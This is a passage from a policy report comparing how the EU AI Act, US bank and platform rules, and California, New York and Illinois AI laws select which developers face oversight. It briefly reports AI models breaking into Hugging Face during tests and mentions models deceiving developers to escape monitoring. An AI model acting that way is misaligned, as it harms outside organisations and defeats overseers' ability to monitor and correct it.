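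Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests and is assessing the replies. Among other things, it asked whether the models had attacked any EU-based organisation.

Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and both breaches happened during tests. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The guidelines partly support this view, because they count a model's lifecycle from the start of its main pre-training run and require developers in the upper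 tier to assess risks from then on.

That argument is fairly strong for a model that the company later sells, but much weaker for one that it only uses internally, because the Act's duties fall on providers who place a model on the EU market. The guidelines do treat some internal use as placing a model on the market, for instance when the use is essential to a service that the company offers to others. Anthropic's staff used the unreleased Model 2 heavily for coding, but lawyers could argue at length about whether that was essential to selling Claude. A developer that intends to release its best model might therefore have to notify the Commission when it plans the training run, and then fall outside the rules by deciding to keep the model for itself.

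### Whether officials would notice in time

Designation hardly matters for closely watched companies, because nearly all their models are above 10^25 FLOP and the same duties apply whichever company is ahead. A well-funded newcomer that planned to sell in Europe would also have to notify the Commission before training. The power to designate matters for developers that get more capability from less compute, and in those cases the Commission has to act first.

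The AI Office has limited staff for this. According to Agence Europe, it had about 140 people in the months before enforcement began, some 40 of them working on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that another 38 would join to monitor companies, from new firms to OpenAI and DeepSeek. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. Many come from the same few developers, which reduces the work, but every rebuttal from a developer behind the frontier takes time that officials could spend looking for unexpectedly capable models. The Scientific Panel could help, though it held its first meeting only in the summer of 2026. The Commission has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, but these are more likely to reveal a breach than a new training method.

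Raising the threshold would free some of that time, but it could miss leading models. On Epoch AI's estimates, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would probably have missed GPT-5, the leading model of August 2025, and the Commission would then have had to designate it individually. A safer way to reduce the work would be to keep the current threshold and deal quickly with rebuttals for models that are clearly behind the leading ones.

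The other difficulty is the Commission's discretion. Because the seven criteria are unweighted, a designated company can always point to a similar competitor that the Commission did not designate, and a foreign government can call the choice protectionism. Officials might also be slow to designate a promising European start-up. Still, the Act handles discretion much better than the order that took Fable 5 offline, because the criteria are public, the company can ask for a reassessment, and a designation adds safety duties without immediately shutting the product down.

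The Commission could reduce both problems by using its power to add benchmarks. It might adopt a delegated act that presumes systemic risk in any model scoring within a set distance of the leader on a named group of tests. The company in Singapore would then have to report its own result, and officials would have less discretion over which developers the rules cover. Developers might train their models to score just below the threshold, and the Commission would have to replace the tests regularly. There would also still be a delay, because a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after meeting such a condition and could publish the weights on the first day.

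## How bank and platform supervisors choose firms

Bank supervisors and the EU's competition officials also have to decide in advance which companies need special rules. Proposals for AI regulation borrow from both, including the idea of supervising a few large developers much as governments supervise large banks. The bank and competition rules have been in force for years, so people drafting AI rules can study what happens when a company grows faster than the drafters expected.

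### The asset threshold for American banks

After the financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to make the collapse of a large financial company less likely and less damaging. The act required the Federal Reserve to set stricter standards for bank holding companies (companies that own banks) with at least $50 billion in assets. These companies had to hold more assets they could quickly turn into cash, undergo stress tests that estimate their losses in a hypothetical recession, and plan for their own orderly failure.

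In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion but let the Fed apply stricter standards to banks with at least $100 billion. The Fed used this discretion in 2019 to create four categories of large bank, with the lightest rules in Category IV. It had already raised the threshold for moving a bank to its large-bank supervisors from $50 billion to $100 billion.

A threshold set in dollars covers more companies every year as the economy grows, which is a reasonable argument for raising it. The Federal Reserve notes that the banking sector's assets grew 37% between 2016 and 2022, while the Fed's supervisory staff shrank by 3%. But a fivefold increase in the threshold was far more than growth required.

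### Silicon Valley Bank outgrew its rules

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. Their deposits tripled its size between 2019 and 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day. California closed it on the morning of 10 March. The bank's parent company had about $212 billion in assets, which was below the new general threshold and more than four times the old one.

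The Fed's review of the failure, published that April, found that the parent entered Category IV in June 2021, when its average assets over four quarters passed $100 billion. Stricter liquidity rules began to apply in July 2022, and the bank then repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive a run of withdrawals. Its first stress test by the Fed was due in 2024, a year after it collapsed.

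Averaging caused little of the delay. A company that triples steadily in size over two years has a four-quarter average about 18% below its current size, so the average crosses a threshold roughly four months after the company's actual size does. The transition periods were much longer, at about a year for the liquidity rules and more than two years for the stress test. An AI law could use averages fairly safely if the duties began soon after a company crossed the threshold.

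Under the rules in force before 2018, the Fed would have put the bank through its first supervisory stress test in 2020. The bank would also have faced a full liquidity requirement. It was still too small for the main trigger, but in 2020 it passed a second trigger of $10 billion in foreign exposure. The Fed estimates that the bank would have been about $8 billion short of the requirement in December 2022 and $14 billion short in February 2023.

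The old rules might not have saved the bank. The Fed's main stress scenarios in those years combined a recession with very low interest rates, the opposite of what caused the bank to fail. The review also concedes that managers might have kept the bank smaller, or its foreign business below $10 billion, to avoid the stricter rules. American Action Forum's *A mea culpa from the Fed* puts more weight on inflation and the Fed's own interest-rate increases than on the 2018 law. But by the Fed's own account, raising the size threshold for its large-bank team delayed closer supervision by at least three years.

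Signature, another bank that failed that month, avoided most of the stricter rules for a different reason. The rules applied to holding companies, and Signature had none (Congressional Research Service, 2023). A law on AI "companies" could leave a similar gap if a leading developer were a partnership, a university laboratory or a foreign parent's subsidiary.

### What the supervisors missed

Supervisors were already watching Silicon Valley Bank and had 31 unresolved criticisms of it when it failed, about three times as many as for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review found that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew and had then been slow to make it fix them.

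Supervisors misjudged Silicon Valley Bank partly because they relied on a measure designed for ordinary banks. They commonly judged the stability of a smaller bank's funding by its share of "core" deposits, which excludes certain kinds of deposit known to be withdrawn quickly. Silicon Valley Bank looked safe on this measure, but its deposits were mostly in large uninsured accounts whose owners knew one another and could all withdraw their money on the same day.

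The supervisors also took too long to change their minds. Between 2017 and 2020, while the bank was growing quickly, the Fed cut its scheduled supervision hours by more than 40%. In March 2021 a new team of 20 people replaced a team of about eight. The new team inherited a satisfactory rating, which made a downgrade harder to justify, and did not rate the bank's governance as poor until August 2022. Staff then spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement to fix the problems, and the bank failed before they delivered it. Even in September 2022, according to the Federal Reserve, the bank was assigned fewer examination resources because it was in the lowest category of large banks.

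An AI regulator could make the same mistake with a company that had been harmless for years. If a small developer found a much better training method, it would still be listed as small in the regulator's records. One remedy the Fed considered, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Recent bank failure reports point to increased scrutiny of US banks*, was to make growing banks prepare before they reached the next tier, so that they could comply without a long transition.

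American policy has since moved the other way, and pressure to relax the rules returned within four years of a failure that had supposedly shown why they mattered. Staff interviewed for the Fed's review said that pressure to meet a higher burden of proof had delayed action against the bank. Yet in 2026 two other bank regulators finalised a rule that sets a higher standard for formal criticism (Sanneh, 2026, *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*). In September the Fed voted 6–1 to average stress test results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Averaging will make capital requirements steadier, but a sudden deterioration will count for only half as much in its first year.

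### Designating companies that are not banks

A threshold for banks would not have covered American International Group (AIG), an insurer that received a federal bailout of $182 billion in the crisis. To address such cases, Dodd-Frank created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators led by the Treasury secretary. The Council can place a company under Fed supervision if its distress or its activities could threaten the country's financial stability. Two-thirds of the voting members, including the secretary, must agree. Like the European Commission's power to designate an AI model below the compute threshold, this power is meant to cover cases that a numerical threshold would exclude.

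The Council has used the power four times. It designated AIG and GE Capital in July 2013, Prudential that September and the insurer MetLife in December 2014, according to Dechert's *And Then There Was One* (2017). By October 2018, none of the four was still designated. The Council released GE Capital in 2016, after the company sold many of its financial businesses. It released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, under an administration that preferred to look at risks across the financial system, according to Insurance Journal's *Treasury Erases ‘Too-Big-to-Fail’ Label on Prudential* (2018).

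MetLife challenged its designation in court and won. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Judge Collyer (2016) found that the Council had departed from its own guidance without explanation and had refused to consider what designation would cost the company. The Council had listed the many firms exposed to MetLife but had not worked out how MetLife's distress would severely damage the financial system. "A summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction", she wrote, as quoted in American Banker's *Damning ruling against FSOC could cripple council*. The government appealed but dropped the case in January 2018.

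The ruling is a warning for anyone drafting a similar power for AI. An agency required to show how a particular model would cause a catastrophe would have even less evidence than the Council, which could study earlier financial crises. The EU's AI Act is easier to apply in this respect because the Commission needs to show only that a model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

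The Council's policy has since changed with each administration. In 2019 it decided to deal first with risky activities, whichever companies carried them out, and to designate a company only if that failed and the benefits justified the costs. In 2023 it dropped those conditions. A proposal in the Federal Register (2026) would restore them and reserve designation for threats of "severe damage on the broader U.S. economy".

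Business groups had asked the Treasury to repeal the 2023 policy. Americans for Financial Reform objects in *FSOC's Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Designations* (2026) that the proposed policy would weaken the Council's authority over insurers, mortgage lenders and private equity firms. The Council was still working on a final version in July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026).

Regulating activities seems well suited to an industry whose leader may change, because a rule on an activity binds newcomers without anyone having to name them. However, the Council cannot write most such rules itself. Under the proposal, it would notify the responsible agency of a risk and ask for a written reply. That would not help with the many AI risks for which no agency is responsible.

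The choice between the two policies has made little practical difference, because the Council has not designated any company since MetLife under either. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), a report by the regulators' inspectors general, found that the committee for designations did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. Officials explained that they had selected no company to discuss, and other committees kept watching for risks. Labonte, in *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks*, calls this part of the regime "effectively defunct". The bank threshold, even at its higher level, still applies to any bank holding company that crosses it, whether or not officials choose to act.

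### The EU's tests for a gatekeeper

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA, is a competition law for the largest online platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Among other duties, gatekeepers must allow rival app stores on their phones and must not rank their own services above competitors'. A company is a gatekeeper if it meets three general criteria, and the law presumes it meets each one if it reaches the numerical thresholds for that criterion.

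| Criterion | Numbers that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | EU sales of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one; and the same service in at least three member states |
| Important gateway between businesses and consumers | At least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
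| Entrenched and durable position | Those user numbers in each of the last three financial years |

A company that meets all the numerical thresholds must notify the Commission within two months. It can argue that it is an exception, but it has to produce the evidence. In the United States, by contrast, the Council had to make the case against MetLife. The Commission has accepted such arguments for Google's Gmail, Microsoft's Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser.

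The Commission can also designate a company that falls below the thresholds if an investigation shows that it meets the general criteria. It did this in April 2024 for the iPad's operating system, which had too few users to meet the thresholds. In November 2025 it began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should be covered in the same way. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments* reports that the Commission aimed to finish within twelve months, which is slow relative to AI development, though quick for competition law.

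The Commission can also designate a company whose position is not yet entrenched but will foreseeably become so in the near future, although it may then impose only some of the duties. It did not use this route for any of the first seven gatekeepers, which were Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft, named in September 2023, and the travel company Booking, named in May 2024.

ByteDance, the closest to a newcomer, argued that TikTok was a challenger to Meta and Alphabet with no entrenched position of its own. The EU's General Court rejected this in July 2024, partly because TikTok had exceeded the user thresholds for years. The look-back worked reasonably well there, since a competition official wants to know whether a lead will last, and three years of high user numbers is good evidence that it will. A safety official has no reason to wait for that evidence, because a model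 can be dangerous on the day it takes the lead. The FRONTIER Act, a proposed American law on AI developers, also has look-back periods.

### Why ChatGPT is not a gatekeeper

The Commission does not appear to have designated any generative AI service under the DMA by December 2026. The main obstacle is that the law covers only the "core platform services" on its list, such as search engines, social networks, app stores, operating systems and cloud computing. EU legislators finished the list in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out.

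The omission also makes the law less effective against existing gatekeepers. The DMA forbids a gatekeeper from requiring customers to use one listed service in order to use another. Google can promote its Gemini chatbot through its other products. Tech Policy Press' *Will the EU designate AI under the Digital Markets Act?* cites legal scholars who argue that this ban may not apply to Gemini until generative AI is on the list.

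The Commission had to review the DMA by May 2026. It found the law "fit for purpose" and declined to add generative AI, according to Machine Herald's *EU Commission Declares DMA Fit for Purpose in First Statutory Review* (2026), an article written by an AI model. The next review is due three years later.

A decision under another EU law suggests that some chatbots might fit the existing list. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires big online services to assess and reduce risks to their users and to society. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that can search, in principle, all websites. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) takes the decision as evidence that the law can cover services that did not exist when it was written. The category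 has stayed useful for longer than one named after a product would have, because it is defined by what a service does.

The fit is only partial, though, because the designation covers ChatGPT's information retrieval and not its conversational side (Stan 2026, *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*). The process was also slow for such a simple test. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* records that in October 2025 OpenAI reported user numbers well above the DSA's threshold of 45 million. The Commission hoped to decide by March 2026 but took until August, by which time the reported figure was 159 million. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, about fifteen months after its first report.

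Bringing ChatGPT under the DMA would take longer. OpenAI easily meets the market-value threshold, but if ChatGPT's search function first had enough European users in 2025, the presumption of an entrenched position could not apply until early 2028. The Commission could act sooner only by opening an investigation.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Banks record their assets in dollars, and auditors check the figures, so the Fed could calculate how many billions Silicon Valley Bank had been short after it failed. Nobody can say how far an AI developer is from being safe, and there is no agreed unit for measuring it. The bank's supervisors relied on a misleading ratio even though they had exact figures, so a regulator relying on training compute or revenue should expect larger errors.

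Company size may also be a less reliable sign of risk in AI than in banking or platform markets. A large bank's collapse does more damage than a small one's because more people and companies have money in it, and a platform with more users has more power over the businesses that need to reach them. But the most dangerous AI model could belong to a company too small to meet a threshold based on assets or user numbers.

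Even the smallest American bank has a supervisor, so thresholds in banking determine how closely officials supervise a bank. About eight people supervised Silicon Valley Bank before it grew large enough to be assigned to a bigger team. In AI, the threshold often determines whether officials supervise a company at all, so setting it too high does more harm than in banking. The closest equivalent to supervision by that small team would be a light reporting duty that starts well below the main threshold, which would at least give officials some information about a company before it took the lead.

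## Regulating large developers: the entity-based proposal and the state laws

A large American bank faces stricter supervision because of its size, whatever products it sells. In July 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed regulating AI in a similar way, by supervising how the companies that spend the most on advanced AI operate. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on large developers, but those laws identify the developers by training compute and revenue. A new company that spends heavily on advanced AI but has no revenue would be fully regulated under the proposal and only lightly under the state laws.

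### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan start from the problems with training compute, which is hard to count and only loosely linked to risk. They doubt that anyone has found a better property of models for a law to use. Researchers do not agree on how to measure dangerous traits, such as a tendency to deceive the developer. A law that named such a trait would also discourage testing, because a company that looked for deception and found it would bring itself under the law.

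It is also hard to say where one model ends and the next begins, because companies adjust their models after release, combine them and connect them to other software. If a law requires a report on every new model, a strict definition of "new" would mean paperwork for every small adjustment, and a loose one could miss an important change. To avoid having to decide what counts as a new model, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could report at regular intervals on major new abilities or dangerous behaviour in anything it is training, storing or running. It would also report big decisions made between those dates.

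Some risks have little to do with any model's properties. A company could guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and uses it to build powerful models. It could hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal checks meant to prevent this.

Other risks depend on how a company uses its models. If a developer privately uses a powerful model to make money on the financial markets, the danger depends partly on the staff, strategies and other systems involved. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company with two models, a highly capable agent that has no secret data about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has such data. Each might be fairly safe alone, but the two together might not be, and a regulator who examined them separately could miss this.

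Rules on particular uses could deal with the trading example, but they would put the burden on users, who may be the ones deceived and who usually can't detect a deceptive tendency that a model picked up in training.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare medicines with financial services. American law regulates drugs one product at a time, which makes sense because a drugmaker's later actions rarely make a pill it has already produced more dangerous. A bank's procedures can fail at any time and suddenly make a safe product risky. AI sold as an online service is more like the bank's product, since the developer keeps changing it and attackers keep finding ways around its safeguards. The comparison is weaker for open-weight models, because a developer can't update or monitor copies on other people's computers.

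### Spending as the trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger is $1 billion of actual or planned research spending in a year. It counts only work on models that are trained on large and varied data and intended to match or exceed typical human reasoning across many subjects. They expect such a threshold to need fewer revisions than one based on models, because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than the technology. Legislators without technical training can also understand a company's spending more easily than its training methods.

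The slow turnover among the top five developers since 2023 mostly supports this. But spending also raises accounting questions. A data centre may train models one week and serve customers the next, and a cloud company may supply chips in exchange for shares. Drafters would need a rule for each case. These questions would matter less than those about compute, because the leading companies probably spend many times $1 billion and any reasonable accounting method would cover them.

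A company might try to evade the threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries that each spend $900 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law has dealt with this tactic before. Bank regulators look at whether companies are under common control, labour law can treat nominally separate employers as one enterprise, and bankruptcy courts can combine related companies' finances. Evasion would also be obvious, because very few companies can build leading models. This reply works well for subsidiaries but is less convincing for two independent companies that each spend $600 million and share their research by contract, because neither controls the other.

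### Dangerous models from smaller companies

The more serious objection is that a high spending threshold leaves out dangerous companies with small budgets. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a future in which models well behind the best could help many people make biological weapons. They argue that the leading companies would still need special rules, since the strongest models would pose risks of their own. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" for everyone else.

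They suggest that if only a few smaller companies had such models, a second set of rules with a lower threshold might cover them, but they doubt the number would stay small for long. They also consider strict limits on who may use or possess powerful models, but think these would endanger personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They are more confident about heavy spending to protect critical infrastructure, probably with the help of frontier models.

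This answer covers companies behind the frontier but barely addresses a company that reaches it on a small budget. The proposal assumes that frontier systems are very expensive to build. DeepSeek's figure of under $6 million does not disprove this, because it covered only a final training run. If a company did take the lead on a small budget, the usual reason for leaving small companies alone, that the greatest risks lie elsewhere, would no longer apply.

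### California's two attempts

California's first bill, SB 1047, applied to models. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version covered any model that was trained with more than 10^26 operations or could reasonably be expected to perform similarly to one that was. The second condition might have covered a newcomer's cheaply trained model, but someone would have had to decide which tests to use to compare performance.

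The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) dropped the performance condition and added the $100 million cost test, calculated at average cloud prices. The bill also applied to any company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million.

Before training, a developer had to protect the model from theft, write a safety plan and be able to carry out a full shutdown. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. From 2026, it also needed an independent audit every year.

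Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and Foley & Lardner (2024) note that he raised concerns about which models it covered. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The new law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but removes the cost test. It counts operations from the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning toward that threshold, which settles a question the Commerce Department's draft reporting rule had left open.

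SB 53 creates two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of any company that controls it, is controlled by it or has the same owner. Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend this common-control approach. Under it, a laboratory owned by a software company with revenue above that amount counts as large as soon as it becomes a frontier developer.

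Every frontier developer must publish basic facts when it releases a frontier model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger, and it must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. A large developer must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The plan must cover internal use and the security of unreleased models. About every three months, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use.

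SB 53 defines critical incidents narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, although a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face hurt nobody, so the law may not have required a report.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a bill closer to SB 1047. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the RAISE Act would have forbidden large developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The text from the New York State Senate also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

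That clause is no longer in the act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, and the legislature amended it in 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The amendment, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the original article with one modelled on SB 53. The new definitions do not mention distillation, and the new article does not ban unreasonably risky releases.

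The loss of the distillation clause matters less for newcomers than for large developers. According to Hunton, the original act's duties fell only on developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training compute, so a start-up that distilled a rival's model for $6 million would have been exempt anyway. The clause would have been more useful for the small, cheap models that large developers distil from their own best ones. Developers now have few duties for those models unless the models' own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

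Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require an independent yearly audit of large developers. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the act's rules on safety plans and disclosure. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

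The three laws use the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, but they differ in other ways.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety plans and audits from January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Large developers must register | No | Every two years | Every year |
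| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| First official report on possible changes to the law | By January 2027 | January 2028 | By January 2029 |

The fines are small for the leading companies. At Anthropic's current rate of sales, $1 million is less than seven minutes' revenue. The fine for failing to register is even smaller, at $1,000 a day. But New York and Illinois must publish lists of the large developers that have filed, which should help because a rival, journalist or former employee could point out who is missing.

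Lawmakers estimate that these states together account for about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so a leading American developer can hardly avoid them.

### Three companies under each rule

Suppose three American companies each offer a model in all three states in 2027.

The established leader had sales of $20 billion last year and spends several billion dollars a year on research. It trained its latest model with 5 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of $400 million.

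The funded laboratory has raised $3 billion and has never sold anything. It spends $1.5 billion a year on research, and its first model took 2 × 10^26 operations and cost $150 million to train.

The cheap newcomer has forty employees, sales of $20 million and a research budget of $30 million. It trained a model with 4 × 10^24 operations for $6 million, and the model matches the leader's.

| Rule | Established leader | Funded laboratory | Cheap newcomer |
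|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | All duties | All duties | No duties |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | All duties | All duties | No duties |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act and SB 315 | All duties | Lighter duties | No duties |

The laboratory has fewer duties under the current laws than under the earlier versions. It must publish its model's intended uses but need not explain how it tests for dangerous abilities. The civil fines in all three laws apply only to large developers, so even these lighter duties are hard to enforce. In California, an employee could still sue it under SB 53 for punishing a whistleblower, according to Wilson Sonsini.

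The revenue test also adds a delay. If the laboratory starts selling its model on 1 March 2027 and earns $2 billion by December, it becomes a large developer on 1 January 2028. Illinois's audit duty begins 90 days later, on 31 March, almost thirteen months after the launch. Newer models would probably have overtaken the laboratory's model by then. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would have covered the laboratory as soon as it planned to spend $1 billion in a year, but officials would have had to learn of the plan.

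If the laboratory kept its model for internal use and had no customers, it might never reach $500 million in revenue and so might never become a large developer. It would then not have to submit the confidential summaries of risks from internal use that the established leader would submit. This is strange because the laws otherwise cover internal models. An established company such as Anthropic has to include an unreleased model in its safety plan if training took more than 10^26 operations.

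None of these rules covers a new developer that spends little. California's legislature acknowledged this gap in SB 53's findings, writing that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

American developers that publish a model's weights are still covered, because the laws treat letting others copy a model as releasing it. New York's law also covers foreign models that operate in the state, so a large Chinese company could have duties there if it trained such a model above the compute threshold. But the laws omit SB 1047's separate test for companies that fine-tune other people's models. On the most natural reading of the new definitions, someone who downloads a frontier model and removes its safeguards is not a frontier developer unless they also use more than 10^26 operations.

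The established leader can also have a capable model that these laws mostly don't cover. The duties to publish safety plans and report incidents apply only to its frontier models, so a small model trained with 10^25 operations falls outside them. California and Illinois encourage but do not require companies to report serious incidents involving such models. Ball and Ramakrishnan would extend the duties to everything the company does, which handles this case much better.

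### Whether revenue should decide who is spared

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a high spending threshold protects competition. Large companies can spread the cost of lawyers and safety staff over huge sales, while the same cost might force a small rival to leave the market or merge. In SB 53's findings, the legislature similarly says it wants to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

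This is a good reason to leave the forty-person newcomer alone while its models are ordinary, but a weak reason to exempt the funded laboratory, which can spend $150 million on one training run and could surely afford to write a safety plan. The compute threshold already exempts nearly every small company, so the revenue test mainly helps the most likely new leaders, which are companies rich enough to train a frontier model that do not yet sell much.

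Gross revenue is one of the ordinary measures of company size that Bommasani and colleagues had warned California against using. The state combines it with compute, so a supermarket chain with billions in sales has no duties unless it trains a frontier model. But the revenue test can still miss a company that leads in AI before it has much revenue. Spending on AI research fits their advice better because it measures the relevant part of the business.

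They also advised against using compute alone, but SB 53 defines its first tier only by compute. The definition does not include the test results they favoured for rules on misuse.

Without waiting for better tests, a legislature could define a large developer as one with either $500 million in revenue or a set amount of annual spending on AI. This would cover well-funded laboratories with little revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention such either-or triggers as a possibility, though their examples combine spending with compute. The definition would still miss a newcomer that spends little, and covering that developer would require a test of what its model can do.

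### Who can change the thresholds

SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold by regulation from 2027, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. But the agency could not have lowered the $100 million cost threshold, so it could not have used this power to cover a newcomer that trained its model for less.

SB 53 gives officials less power. Each year the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The department has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if a definition covers them, how simple it is to apply and whether outsiders can check it. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended almost the same criteria. They also wanted governments to be able to replace a measure, because a new compute threshold would not help if compute stopped being a useful guide. The department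 can recommend a replacement too, but passing a bill would still take months.

New York's new office for AI developers can write rules to implement the state's law and may consider extra reporting requirements, but the law does not expressly let it change the thresholds. Illinois officials will only make recommendations.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. Both descriptions are fair for now, since the laws share the same thresholds but differ in their deadlines and audit rules. The thresholds may soon diverge too. If California lowered its compute threshold before the other states did, a company could qualify as a frontier developer under California's law but not under Illinois's.

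A 2026 bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would block for three years any state law that specifically regulates the development of AI models. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* predicts that the draft would most affect laws like these three. The draft keeps the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, but a company would also need more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer. The funded laboratory would then be free of even its lighter duties until its revenue passed that level.

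## The FRONTIER Act: three tiers of developer in a proposed US law

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft in June 2026. Seven weeks later, they and two more House members from each party introduced H.R. 9925, a much shorter bill that grew out of the same project, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

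The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bill starts from the same compute threshold as the state laws, 10^26 operations. It then sorts developers into three tiers by revenue and spending, with more duties for the richer ones. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run most of the system.

### Who is in each tier

| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
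|---|---|---|---|
| Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Revenue over the past 36 months | No minimum | Over $50 million | Over $5 billion |
| AI spending over the past 36 months | No minimum | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Duties | A public report with each new model; incident reports | Also a published safety framework, a yearly audit and registration | Also continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |
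| Time to comply after first qualifying | None | 90 days | 90 days |

Companies that are already large when the act passes would get a year instead of 90 days.

The Act defines AI spending as money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company records it in its accounts. This settles some of the accounting questions raised by Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold. The definition doesn't list the cost of serving customers, so a company would still have to divide the bill for a data centre used for both training and serving customers.

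The FRONTIER Act checks a company's total revenue and spending over a 36-month period on the first day of every month, so a company can qualify within weeks of making its first sale. Unlike the three-year test in the EU's Digital Markets Act, it doesn't require a company to reach the threshold in each year.

The funded laboratory in the comparison of state laws spends $1.5 billion a year, starts selling its model on 1 March 2027 and earns $2 billion by December. It would probably pass $50 million in revenue during March, and if the FRONTIER Act had already been in force for a year, that would make it a large developer on 1 April. It would then have to publish its framework and hire an auditor by 30 June, four months after launch. Illinois's audit duty would start to apply almost thirteen months after launch.

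Companies must count the revenue and spending of their affiliates. US legal definitions of an affiliate usually cover both direct control and control through an intermediary, but the bill mentions only control through an intermediary. Under a literal reading, a laboratory would not have to count the revenue of a software company that owned it outright. This is probably a drafting error, and adding "directly or" would fix it.

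### What each tier has to do

Every frontier developer would have to publish a report by the time it releases a frontier model, covering things like the model's intended uses, restrictions and languages. The report would have to include any assessment of catastrophic risk made under the developer's safety framework. A developer below the large tier would not need a framework, so it could leave that part empty.

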